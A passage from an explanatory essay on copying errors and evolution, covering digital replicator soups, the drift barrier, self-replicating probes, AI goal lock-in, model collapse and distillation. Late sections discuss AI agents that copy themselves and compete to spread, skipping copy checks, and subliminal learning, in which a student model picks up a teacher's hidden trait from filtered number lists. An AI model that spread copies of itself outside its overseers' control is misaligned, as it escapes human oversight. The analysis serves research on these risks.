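Nothing in the simulation rewarded copying. But a program that copied itself over its partner became two programs, and those two could do the same to others. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the contents of the soup, because a soup full of similar programs compresses much better than random bytes do. They made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

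| Kind of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, imposed mutation rate of 0.024% | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random start, no imposed mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator, stopped early | 128 | 22% |

Takeovers were at least as common without imposed mutations as with them. The difference between 40% and 50% is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but it doesn't show that mutation hindered replicators, because the researchers had also fixed the pairings. In separate runs that varied only the mutation rate, takeovers were about as common at zero as at the default rate.

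Most of the takeovers in the long runs probably did not come from replicators already present in the random starting bytes. In the short runs, 128 epochs gave such a replicator time to take over, but only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover. A single replicator often fails, as the 22% figure shows, mainly because its partner may overwrite it first. Allowing for such failures, perhaps 1% or 2% of the random soups contained a replicator at the start, far too few to explain takeovers in half the long runs.

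Most of the replicators must therefore have arisen while the soup was running. In the runs without mutation, copy instructions never wrote the wrong byte. New sequences arose because programs copied fragments into odd places, overwrote parts of one another and changed byte values with the add and subtract instructions. These changes were undirected in the same sense as mutations. The result contradicts the simple claim that undirected adaptation needs errors in copying symbols.

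### How much the interactions contribute

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly through this kind of self-modification. Two of them and three new colleagues have since weakened that conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a test that detects a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover and could measure separately how replicators first appear and how they spread.

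In an ordinary soup, the researchers tested about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Drawing entirely random tapes took about 29 million, but drawing instructions for half the bytes and non-instructions for the other half took only 450,000. Random mutation found a replicator after 1.9 million programs, even when it changed just one byte in 200 at a time, provided that the new bytes came from a well-suited mix. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it lets them spread and take over a soup, which programs that mutate in isolation can't do.

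The later results do not overturn those of the earlier runs without mutation. Rewriting can replace random mutation as a source of variation even if it searches no better. Knierim and colleagues blocked every copying operation, so programs could alter bytes only by adding and subtracting. A replicator still appeared within 50 million epochs in about 40% of those runs, although it could not spread.

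Their test also shows how loosely a successful program can copy itself. It runs each candidate next to random partners for five generations, in several parallel lines, and counts the bytes that end up the same. A candidate needs only 48 matching bytes out of 64 to qualify. Some replicators copy their working code and leave some of the partner's bytes in place. Others write their offspring backwards, so only every second generation matches the original. Requiring exact copies would have excluded many programs that reproduce reliably.

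Self-modification doesn't always produce replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw none arise in billions of executions. When they put a replicator in, it quickly took over. But the shortest one they managed to write was 60 bytes long, and even in a modified version of the language it was 25 bytes. They suspect that replicators of this length are too rare to turn up in a random soup.

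There is less evidence about what happens after replicators take over without mutation. The runs without imposed mutation measured whether replicators took over, and the best accounts of later evolution come from soups with mutation. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), for example, the programs were 32 bytes long and used the instructions of the Z80, a real processor. Each program had a 1 in 64 chance per epoch of getting a new random byte. The first replicators to dominate copied themselves two bytes at a time, with a long chain of instructions that filled the program. Replicators that used a single block-copy instruction later displaced them. The new replicators needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for code that solved mathematical tasks.

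The newer replicators also took over when solving tasks brought no benefit, though more slowly. Cicala and colleagues attribute this to the replicators' greater tolerance of mutations, since a random change is less likely to hit the few bytes that matter. That advantage would disappear if nothing damaged the programs. Even without imposed mutation, programs in the soup can damage one another by overwriting, so a compact replicator might keep some of its advantage, but the experiment did not test this.

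### Exact symbols and exact programs

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) separates replication, the copying of genetic information, from reproduction, the making of a new individual. In the usual account, variation comes from imperfect replication. Tierra and the BFF soup show that it can also come from imperfect reproduction, even if the computer copies each symbol perfectly. The per-symbol error rate μ can therefore be zero while offspring still differ from their parents, so U = μL no longer gives the number of inherited differences per copy.

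Whether undirected adaptation stops without copying errors therefore depends on what counts as an error. If only wrongly copied symbols count, adaptation can continue for as long as programs rearrange, overwrite or recombine what they copy, because offspring can then differ from their parents even when every symbol is copied exactly. But if an error is any unintended difference between a whole program and its offspring, adaptation without errors stops once selection and chance have used up the existing variety.

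For an ordinary weight file, the two kinds of exactness coincide. The model doesn't run while a computer copies its file, and it doesn't determine where the copy begins and ends. Neighbouring files on the disk don't overwrite it. Combining two models is deliberate modification. An AI agent that copied itself by running its own commands would be more like one of Ray's programs. Besides its weights, it might depend on written instructions, stored notes and software tools. If it left out the notes, every file it did copy could match its checksum, but the new agent would still behave differently from the old one.

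## Whether copying accuracy stays high over long times

In the formulas for the error threshold and the ratchet, the error rate is fixed. In living things it can evolve, because genomes contain the genes for their own copying and repair enzymes. Biologists call a mutation that raises the error rate a mutator and one that lowers it an antimutator. Whether copying stays accurate over many generations depends on which of the two spreads.

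### Why selection usually lowers the error rate

A more accurate copier leaves descendants with fewer harmful mutations. Average fitness at mutation–selection balance is e^(−U) in an asexual population, so a lineage with U = 0.05 ends up about 5% fitter than an otherwise identical one with U = 0.1. The advantage roughly equals the reduction in U.

Lynch (2016), in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, gets the same result by multiplying the change in U by the harm s that each mutation does and by the number of generations a mutation stays in the same genome as the gene that caused it. Without recombination, selection takes about 1/s generations to remove a mutation, so s cancels out and the advantage equals the change in U. With free recombination, the mutation and its cause separate after about two generations, and the advantage shrinks to 2s times the change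 in U, which is one-fiftieth as large when s = 0.01. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, simulated asexual and sexual populations with s = 0.07, and an antimutator took over the asexual ones 6.4 times as often. File copying involves no recombination, so the asexual formula is the relevant one.

Helpful mutations, by contrast, favor less accurate copying. A mutator produces more of them, and without recombination it stays in the same genome as those that succeed and spreads with them. Lafond and colleagues describe a laboratory population of *E. coli* in which a mutator appeared after about 25,000 generations and raised the mutation rate 150-fold. Within about another 10,000 generations, two antimutators had arisen, each of which halved the rate. So accuracy can fall a long way in a lineage that is doing well, and then partly recover.

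### Why it stops short of zero

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, no answer seemed possible to him at the time. Biologists now have two main answers, besides the fact that some mutations are helpful.

One possible limit on copying accuracy is that greater accuracy takes more time and energy. If an antimutator, a mutation that makes copying more accurate, slows reproduction by a fraction c, it spreads only if it lowers U, the number of harmful mutations per copy, by more than c. A microbe with 0.003 harmful mutations per copy would gain from perfect copying only if it slowed reproduction by less than 0.3%. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, however. Lafond and colleagues find well-supported examples only in RNA viruses,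 and Lynch doubts that it matters much in cells, since copying DNA takes less than 1% of a cell's energy. Cells also seem able to copy more accurately than they usually do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that populations that had lost one DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

Lynch's own answer is the drift barrier. As copying improves, there is less damage left to prevent, and each further improvement is worth less. Eventually the benefit is so small that chance overrides it. For an asexual population with one copy of each gene, this happens when

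λU < 1/N_e

where λ is the fraction of harmful errors that the antimutator removes. N_e, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would be as strong as it is in the real one. For an antimutator that removes 10% of errors, the barrier is at U = 0.01 in a population of 1,000 and at U = 0.00001 in a population of a million.

Under Kimura's approximation, an antimutator's advantage shrinks as U falls. In a population of 1,000, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 0.1% chance of taking over. An antimutator that removes 10% of errors has a 2% chance if U is 0.1, a 0.23% chance if U is 0.01, and a 0.11% chance if U is 0.001, at which point selection barely favors it over a neutral mutation.

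Chance alone would make the error rate wander up and down, so the hypothesis also assumes that mutators arise more often than antimutators, because there are more ways to break a repair gene than to improve one. This bias keeps pushing the error rate up, and selection pushes it down until it gets close to the barrier. Lafond and colleagues find the assumption plausible but note that there is little direct evidence for it.

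The drift-barrier hypothesis predicts that larger populations have lower mutation rates, and across the tree of life they do. In Lynch's data, a tenfold larger effective population goes with a mutation rate about 5.5 times lower in protein-coding DNA, where the simplest version of the theory predicts ten times. The evidence within vertebrates is weaker. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time affected both population size and mutation rate, and population size had no independent effect. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* points out that effective population size varies much less among vertebrates than between vertebrates and microbes, so the theory has less variation to explain. The drift barrier probably explains the broad pattern but not much of the detail.

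If U were exactly zero, the genes for copying would also pass on unchanged, so no mutator could arise and copying would stay perfect. But according to the drift-barrier hypothesis, selection can't reduce U to zero in a finite population, and as long as U is above zero, a mutator may appear and spread by chance.

### Selection and the best error rate for adaptation

Some errors are useful to a population that still has a lot of adapting to do. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida to test whether selection settles on the error rate that produces the fastest long-term improvement. Their populations had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each, and every logic function a program learned to perform doubled its running speed.

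They first tested 15 fixed error rates, from 0.00001 to 10 errors per copy, for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6, including harmless errors. They then let the rate evolve by giving each offspring a 50% chance of a rate slightly different from its parent's. Greater accuracy carried no penalty.

The evolved rates ended far below the best rate of 4.6 errors per copy, whether the populations started at 10 or at 0.001. In those that started at 10, the rate fell to the best value and then kept falling. Their final fitness was equivalent to about 15 doublings of the ancestor's, compared with about four doublings for populations that started at 0.001 and 48 for populations held at the best rate.

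Selection favours whatever reproduces faster now, and making fewer copying errors gives an immediate advantage. Clune and colleagues ran programs with the mutation rate best for long-term adaptation in competition with identical programs that made no copying errors. In all 50 runs, the error-free programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, even though being error-free left them unable to adapt any further.

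Whether selection lowers the error rate too far depends on the fitness landscape. In a simpler version of Avida, the researchers could control how many harmful changes a program had to pass through before it reached a better design. When there were few or none, the error rates that evolved were close to the best rate. When there were more, the rates fell to a small fraction of it, because a program that made many errors suffered the harm long before it found anything useful. A lower error rate also leads to further declines, because the next improvement takes longer to appear and still more accurate programs have more time to take over.

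Avida made it easy for copying accuracy to evolve because the error rate was a separate number that the system adjusted without altering any of the program's instructions. In a real copier, the parts that determine accuracy may also have other functions.

### Neural networks that copy their own designs

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, built replicators of this kind. Each was a neural network that had to learn two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of 100 bits. One such string was its own genotype, the inherited description of its design. The population had 1,000 members and began as copies of one ancestor. A generation went like this:

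1. A separate network, which the researchers had trained beforehand and then left unchanged, translated each genotype into a few lines of Python code. The code specified the network's layers and some of its settings. If the code didn't run, that individual died.
2. The surviving networks started with random weights and trained on 57,000 images of digits and 57,000 artificial genotypes.
3. Each trained network classified 3,000 new images and, alongside each one, produced a copy of its own genotype.
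4. The share of images it classified correctly determined how many offspring it could expect. The simulation drew the next generation from the copies, including any mistakes in them.

Nobody set a mutation rate. The errors were simply the networks' own failures to copy.

In the first 15 generations, the networks averaged two to seven errors per copy. The ancestor's settings put too much training effort into recognising digits, and mutations that shifted effort towards copying spread quickly. In the last 500 of the 6,000 generations, the networks averaged about 0.04 errors per copy. Some later antimutators lowered the error rate by 2% to 13% while reducing classification accuracy by less than 0.1%. The benefit outweighed the lost accuracy because bad copies often didn't run.

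Mutations could also improve image classification while making copying less accurate. In generation 805, one mutation moved a layer of the network from the copying task to the image task. Classification accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, but copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and the share of offspring whose code ran fell from 99.9% to 6.3%. Fitness in this experiment is classification accuracy multiplied by offspring survival, so it fell from about 0.93 to 0.06.

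This mutator nearly died out, as would be expected, but it left one offspring with six further mutations, three of which reversed earlier changes. Together the six restored accurate copying and left classification accuracy at 94%, slightly better than before the mutator appeared. The three that weren't reversals later spread through the whole population. The brief collapse in copying accuracy let the lineage acquire several changes at once, which would have been very unlikely at its usual error rate.

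Copying accuracy also depended on the network's input. When Shvartzman and Ram replaced the familiar digits with random images, copying errors increased 2.3-fold, even though the network's genotype and weights had not changed.

The drift barrier probably didn't stop the decline at 0.04. If most of the remaining errors were harmful, removing half of them would still have raised fitness by up to 2%, or 20 times 1/N. It is more likely that copying more accurately would have hurt performance on the image task, or that the run was too short. Shvartzman and Ram suggest that accuracy could have improved further. They ran the full 6,000 generations only once, at about 17 minutes per generation, so another run might have ended at a different rate.

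The networks passed on a short description of a design, but not their weights. Each network could have up to two million weights and learned them afresh by training, so damage to them could not build up from one generation to the next. The experiment is therefore a model of evolving accuracy more than of copying a trained AI system.

### When accuracy comes from outside

A weight file doesn't encode its own copier, so no change to the file can be a mutator. Engineers can bring U close to zero in one step by checking every copy. They don't have to wait for antimutators to arise, and the drift barrier doesn't limit how low they can bring U.

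They can also reverse that choice in one step. A company might skip verification to save time, or move an old archive to cheaper storage that nobody checks. Accuracy stays high only as long as someone keeps funding and running the checks.

The distinction matters most for an AI agent that controls its own copying. If many such agents compete to spread, and each passes on its copying procedure along with its weights, then checking copies is a heritable trait. The rule for antimutators applies, so in the short run selection favors checking only if it slows reproduction by less than U. If unchecked copying ruins at most 0.16% of copies, as the estimate for isolated bit flips suggests, an agent that spends 1% of its time on checksums will spread more slowly than one that skips them. Bursts of errors or a less reliable network would make checking more valuable. But competing agents won't necessarily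 keep using perfect copying just because it is available. Someone outside the competition could ensure that they do by refusing to run unverified copies.

### Machines designed not to evolve

Engineers discussed this kind of control well before large AI models existed. In the 1980s and 1990s, some expected molecular nanotechnology to produce tiny machines that could copy themselves, and worried that these machines might mutate and spread. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop on the subject, and guidelines followed in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines proposed voluntary self-regulation, with the early rules on recombinant DNA research as a precedent. Advocates of this approach reasoned that bacteria mutate because evolution shaped them, but that designers could suppress mutation in machines with ordinary error correction.

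Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, required an acceptable assembler to be incapable of "natural evolution". They favoured a broadcast architecture, in which the machines receive their building instructions from a central computer and store no copy that could be damaged and passed on. A later version of the Foresight Institute guidelines goes further and recommends factories made of specialised tools, none of which can replicate.

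*To evolve or not to evolve* describes a plan for self-replicating machines on the Moon that combines error-correcting codes with other barriers. The codes protect the instructions, and fixed neural weights prevent the machines from learning. The machines also need sodium and chlorine from Earth and certain metals from a central lunar store, so people can stop replication by withholding these supplies.

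They had good reason not to, because a machine can inherit defects that aren't in its blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm that builds other arms with the same fault, "even with an unchanged blueprint". They also quote a question from Eliezer Yudkowsky about prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. A designer would have to rule out the mechanical equivalent. The fault in Phoenix's arm is a copying error by the definition used here, since later copies inherit it, but checksums of the blueprint wouldn't detect it.

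### Whether space probes would break down

This kind of physical error might explain why nobody has found a self-replicating probe from another civilisation. Even slow probes could in principle reach every star in the galaxy in a time that is short compared with the galaxy's age, so some people conclude that no other civilisation has ever existed to send them. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues instead that errors lead to more errors in any self-replicating system whose parts have limited accuracy, so every lineage of probes eventually breaks down. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

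Kowald calls this an error catastrophe, but it differs from Eigen's error threshold. In Eigen's model, errors damage the sequence but don't make copying less accurate. In a machine that builds machines, a defect can also make the next round of building worse.

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let q be the share of a probe's parts that are defective. Suppose each probe adds new defects at a rate a and passes on its own defects multiplied by b:

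next q = a + b·q

With a = 1% and b = 0.5, the share of bad parts settles at 2%, and the lineage can continue indefinitely if probes work with that many. With b = 1.1, the defects multiply, and every part is bad after about 25 generations. Limited accuracy alone therefore doesn't end a lineage. The catastrophe requires b to be at least 1, so that defects don't die out as they pass from parent to offspring.

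Kowald claims that the optimal design always leads to catastrophe when resources and lifespans are finite. Those assumptions might lead a designer to accept some errors, since accuracy uses up material and time, and a probe that will eventually be lost has less use for it. But "optimal" depends on the goal. The fastest design over the next few generations may be a poor one for crossing the galaxy, just as the error-free programs in Avida won quickly and then stopped adapting. Unlike natural selection, an engineer can plan for later generations, and may accept slower probes in exchange for a lower b. Kowald's explanation also has to hold for every civilisation, because a single successful lineage would be enough to fill the galaxy.

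The usual reply to Kowald is that error-correcting codes solve the problem, which is true for the blueprint. If the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and each hop covers 10 light years, the longest chain has about 10,000 generations. Even if the probes made 100 billion copies in total, a 256-bit checksum would make it extremely unlikely that any probe accepted a randomly corrupted blueprint.

Error-correcting codes don't fix physical faults such as a worn bearing. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) also distinguishes physical errors from errors in data, and leaves the physical ones to measurement, feedback control and testing. Those methods can keep b below 1 if a probe tests each new part against its blueprint and rejects those that don't match. The measuring instruments are also copies and could become inaccurate, but probes can recalibrate some of them against natural standards.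 Atoms of a given element emit the same wavelengths of light everywhere, so a probe can use that light to recover its standard of length without a ruler copied from its parent.

Other physical limits may be harder to get around. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a practising metallurgist suspects that the real constraints are making every necessary material from what a probe finds on arrival and keeping materials sound through journeys of 10,000 years or more. Those problems could stop probes in the first few generations, even if no copying errors built up. Kowald identifies a way machine lineages can fail, but doesn't show that they all must.

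### Preserving an AI's goals

An AI system that stayed near its data centres would avoid most of those hardships. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly. They add that institutions run by such systems could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about what would be possible, not a forecast. Digital error correction is an important part of their argument.

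The storage premise is the strongest. Suppose an archive splits a file into 100 pieces and uses an error-correcting code to expand them into 200, any 100 of which can rebuild the file. Each year 10% of the pieces fail at random, checksums identify the bad ones, and the archive replaces them. The chance of losing the file is about 3 × 10^−47 in a given year and about 3 × 10^−35 over a trillion years. Storing two plain copies of each of the original 100 pieces would take up the same space, but the chance of losing some part of the file in the first year would be 63%.

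These tiny numbers hold only if the pieces fail independently. If a fault in the repair software, a war or a deliberate attack destroyed the whole archive once in a million years on average, the file would last about a million years on average, however many pieces it had. Storing the pieces far apart, on different hardware with different software, makes such events rarer. But once independent failures are rare enough, the file's lifetime depends almost entirely on these shared causes, and nobody can measure in advance how often such rare events happen.

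The next premise is that goals can be stored. If an AI's goals are whatever its weights make it do, copying the weights preserves the goals, along with any flaws, even if nobody can read the goals from the weights. If people write the goals down in words, exact storage preserves the words, but a later system may interpret them differently. Keeping a runnable copy of the original AI helps, since later systems could start it, ask how it would apply the goals to a new case, and shut it down before it changed.

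Somebody then has to consult the original and act on its answers, because the archive can't enforce anything itself. A successor that had come to prefer other goals could ignore it, so the plan needs working systems that check one another and replace any that deviate. The plan also needs protection from rivals, because a lineage that makes no errors and no deliberate changes can't adapt to a changing environment and may lose to competitors that can. With error correction, an institution that has no serious competitors could stay as it was for much longer. The argument is therefore most convincing for a single dominant power, whose dominance would have to come from something other than error correction.

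### Exact symbols in a changing world

Some critics in the AI safety field object that exact code isn't enough to prevent drift. A flipped bit is easy to correct by comparing it with a stored original, but there is no such original for an AI's effects on the world. An AI that maintained itself would keep learning, replacing its hardware and building new parts, and some variants would persist or spread better than others. The critics consider this evolution, and argue that no controller could predict the effects of all those variants well enough to stop it.

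For that last step, variants must pass on their differences, and some must leave more copies than others. If every replacement part comes from the same verified blueprint and passes the same tests, replacing a part removes most of its differences. The critics' argument is strongest where differences escape such checks, for example in what a system has learned or in tools that build other tools. The critics also don't estimate whether the process would take a century or a billion years, which would be very different problems.

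The point about effects holds even without evolution. Suppose an AI has a fixed instruction to protect the citizens of a certain country, and the country later splits in two. Every bit of the instruction is intact, but it no longer determines whom the AI should protect. Later systems could consult the original AI, which would answer the same question the same way each time. But it would know only what those systems told it about the split, and they would choose how to describe it. It might also respond oddly to circumstances unlike any in its training, much as Shvartzman and Ram's networks copied less accurately when shown random images.

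The AI could learn about the new circumstances instead, but then it would no longer be identical to the stored original. A checksum would show that it had changed, but not whether it still had the same goals.

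## What is lost when AI systems are retrained, compressed or retold

A developer can copy an AI system exactly, but can also pass it on by retraining it or by rounding its weights to save space. Sometimes the models stay the same and only a text passes from one to the next. Something can be lost in each of these cases. As with files, whether the losses build up depends largely on whether each version is made from the previous one or from a saved original.

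### Training on another model's output

A generative model learns from examples how common different texts or images are, and then produces new ones. When each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the result is what Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Later the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

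They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, and text from Wikipedia. They trained the model further on the real text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and used those continuations to train the next generation. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The first model scored 34, and later generations trained without real data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, scores worsened only slightly.

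Newspapers compared the process to inbreeding and warned that AI-written text on the web would damage future models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, objected that many of the alarming studies delete all earlier data after every generation, which developers of large models don't do. Deleting the data does make the mechanism easy to see, though, even with just a bell curve.

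### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Two numbers define a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution: its mean and its variance V, the average squared distance from the mean. One generation goes like this:

1. The current curve produces n random numbers.
2. A statistician calculates the average of those numbers and their average squared distance from it. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the n numbers most probable.
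3. The statistician uses the two values to define the next curve and throws the old numbers away.

The new variance tends to be slightly too small. The numbers lie a squared distance of V from the true mean on average, but they lie a little closer to their own average, because that average has shifted towards them. The shift accounts for V/n, so the expected new variance is V(1 − 1/n). After t generations it is

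V(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, and about 37% is left after 100 generations.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives the probability distribution for each step, which implies that about half of all runs have less than 13% of their original variance left after 100 generations. The average is higher, at 37%, because a minority of runs keep much more by chance.

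Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in step 2 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average across runs stays constant only because ever fewer runs have an ever larger variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000.

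Collapse is very slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples per generation. With a million examples per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. They also found that a word occurring c times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−c/k) chance of surviving k generations, so a word with 100 occurrences has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

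The variance that each run loses reappears as differences between runs. In the maximum-likelihood version, the centre of the curve drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original centre grows by exactly the amount that the expected variance falls. After 100 generations with n = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains within each curve, and the other 63% is variance between the curves' centres. Many separate lineages together therefore cover much the same range as the original, although each one has narrowed.

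### The same loss in a population

Suppose a haploid population, in which each member has one copy of each gene, has N members and no mutation or selection. Let H be the probability that two members carry different variants of a gene. Two members of the next generation share a parent with probability 1/N, in which case they carry the same variant. Otherwise they differ with probability H. Diversity therefore falls from H to H(1 − 1/N) in one generation. The factor 1 − 1/N is the same as for the bell curve, with N in place of n.

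Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that if each model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training sample, retraining on samples from the previous model is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. The training set is the population, and the examples are its members. A word that occurs once in a large training set has a 36.8% chance of being absent from the next, the same chance that a lone neutral mutant has of leaving no offspring.

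The final outcomes match too. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that in the Wright–Fisher model, every copy of a gene present at the start has the same chance of eventually taking over, so a variant with 20% of the copies has a 20% chance of doing so. Shumailov and colleagues derive the same rule for a model with a finite set of possible outputs. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already described the loss of variety in language models as fixation by drift.

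Muller's ratchet is a poorer match, because it needs a steady supply of harmful mutations and there are none here. Gilestro compares the irreversibility of model collapse to the ratchet, but his model leaves out the mutations that drive the ratchet. Model collapse isn't a case of the error threshold either. Past that threshold, the best sequence is lost even in an infinite population, whereas the loss in the Gaussian example goes to zero as n grows. More accurate file copying doesn't reduce the loss, because the loss comes from examples that are never drawn.

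### What keeping the original data changes

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output accumulated alongside the original data. The second result held across a range of model types and sizes. The paper also proved, in a simplified setting, that when data accumulates, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

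The drift calculation gives the same answer. If generation t trains on all t·n examples so far, the expected loss of diversity in that generation is 1/(n·t²) instead of 1/n. These losses add up to only about 1.64/n however long the process runs, so with n = 100 the pool keeps about 98% of the diversity. The original examples never leave the pool, and each new batch is a smaller part of it.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and that fresh real data may be necessary in every generation. The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group disagreed because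 it had stopped rising.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result called "strong model collapse", in which even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This limits what more data can achieve, but it doesn't mean that each generation of a lineage is worse than the one before.

A small amount of real data in each generation can preserve most of the diversity. Suppose each generation trains on m real examples and n examples from the previous model, where m is much smaller than n. In Gilestro's model, diversity then settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity in the real data. One real example per generation keeps about two thirds of it and ten keep about 95%, whether n is a thousand or a billion. The size of n has little effect because a larger n reduces the share of real examples but slows drift by the same factor. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable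 Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports a related result for repeated Gaussian estimation. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and so does a share that falls towards zero slowly enough. However, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly when real data are scarce.

A lineage can keep 95% of its diversity and still lose most of its rare knowledge. An item with frequency p appears in a batch of m real examples with probability 1 − e^(−mp), so an item that makes up one example in 10,000 appears in 0.1% of batches of ten and 63% of batches of 10,000. The real data also have to cover the right subject. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that a fixed number of real examples saved about half of one topic's rare items when they all came from that topic, and 7% when they were spread over all ten.

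Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar view. They think developers can avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse by continuing their ordinary practices, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. The later results support both conclusions.

A model can even train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the source of the data is stable. For example, if a thousand models train on the output of one unchanging model, each is only one generation removed from it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any of its data come, directly or through other models, from a source without a stable supply of data of its own.

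### How well the drift formula predicts real models

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) compared the formula with language models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. The main model predicted each word from the two before it. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some from the book and the rest generated by the previous model. Le counted how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) were left in the training text. For the prediction, he drew words at random according to their frequencies in the previous text, without fitting anything to the results.

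| Share of fresh text in each generation (Darwin) | Rare words left after 12 generations | Left according to drift alone | Found in the fresh text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | none |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 60% |

The prediction was accurate to within three percentage points in every generation of both books. When Le kept all the earlier text as well, no rare words were lost overall.

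Neural networks can collapse faster or slower than the formula predicts. Le trained a small network that writes one character at a time, and it misspelled most rare words in its first generation. After six generations without fresh text, only 4% of the rare words were left. Gilestro found that some networks assigned probability to items they had never seen, which slowed collapse. An image generator favoured its most common outputs, which sped collapse up. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit, differing in numeral and stroke thickness, and was down to one within 15 generations. With about 10% real images in each generation, it kept all 30.

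After ten generations of training on its own output, OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words, whereas drift predicts 33%. Le suspects that the pretrained weights explain the difference. Every generation in his experiment started from the same published version of OPT-125m, which had already learned those words from a much larger body of text and so served as an archive. Shumailov and colleagues also restarted from a pretrained model in each generation, so their models didn't inherit solely from the previous generation either.

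Developers can undo the losses by training a new model on saved training data. The latest model's output can't replace that data because it lacks whatever the lineage has lost. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its reference never recovered the missing items, whatever real data it received afterwards.

An archive of real data has a limit of its own, which is that the facts in it may no longer be true. Le models this as well. Suppose fresh data supply a share a of all facts in each generation, copying from the previous model preserves a known fact with probability c, and a share v of facts change. The share q that the model has right follows

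next q = a + (1 − a)·c·(1 − v)·q

With a = 0.3, perfect copying (c = 1) and facts that don't change, the model ends up with every fact right. If 10% of facts change in each generation, its accuracy settles at about 81%, and the other 19% of its answers are out of date. Better copying can't raise its accuracy, because c is already 1.

Le tested the model by training OPT-125m on 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. He measured a and c while the facts stayed fixed, then used those values to predict the rates of correct and outdated answers. The predictions were within three percentage points on average for all but the most frequent facts. Models that started from their predecessor's weights rather than from scratch retained more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

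### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation is deliberate training on model output. A developer has one model, the teacher, answer many prompts, and trains another, the student, to give the same answers. The student may miss anything in the teacher that those prompts didn't bring out. Le mentions earlier work in which repeatedly distilling a model into a copy of itself could improve the student, but also gradually narrowed what it had learned.

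A student can also acquire traits that seem to be absent from its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

1. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
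2. They discarded every answer that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained the student on the numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 different questions designed to reveal its favourite animal, 100 times each.

In many cases the student named the teacher's animal far more often than before.

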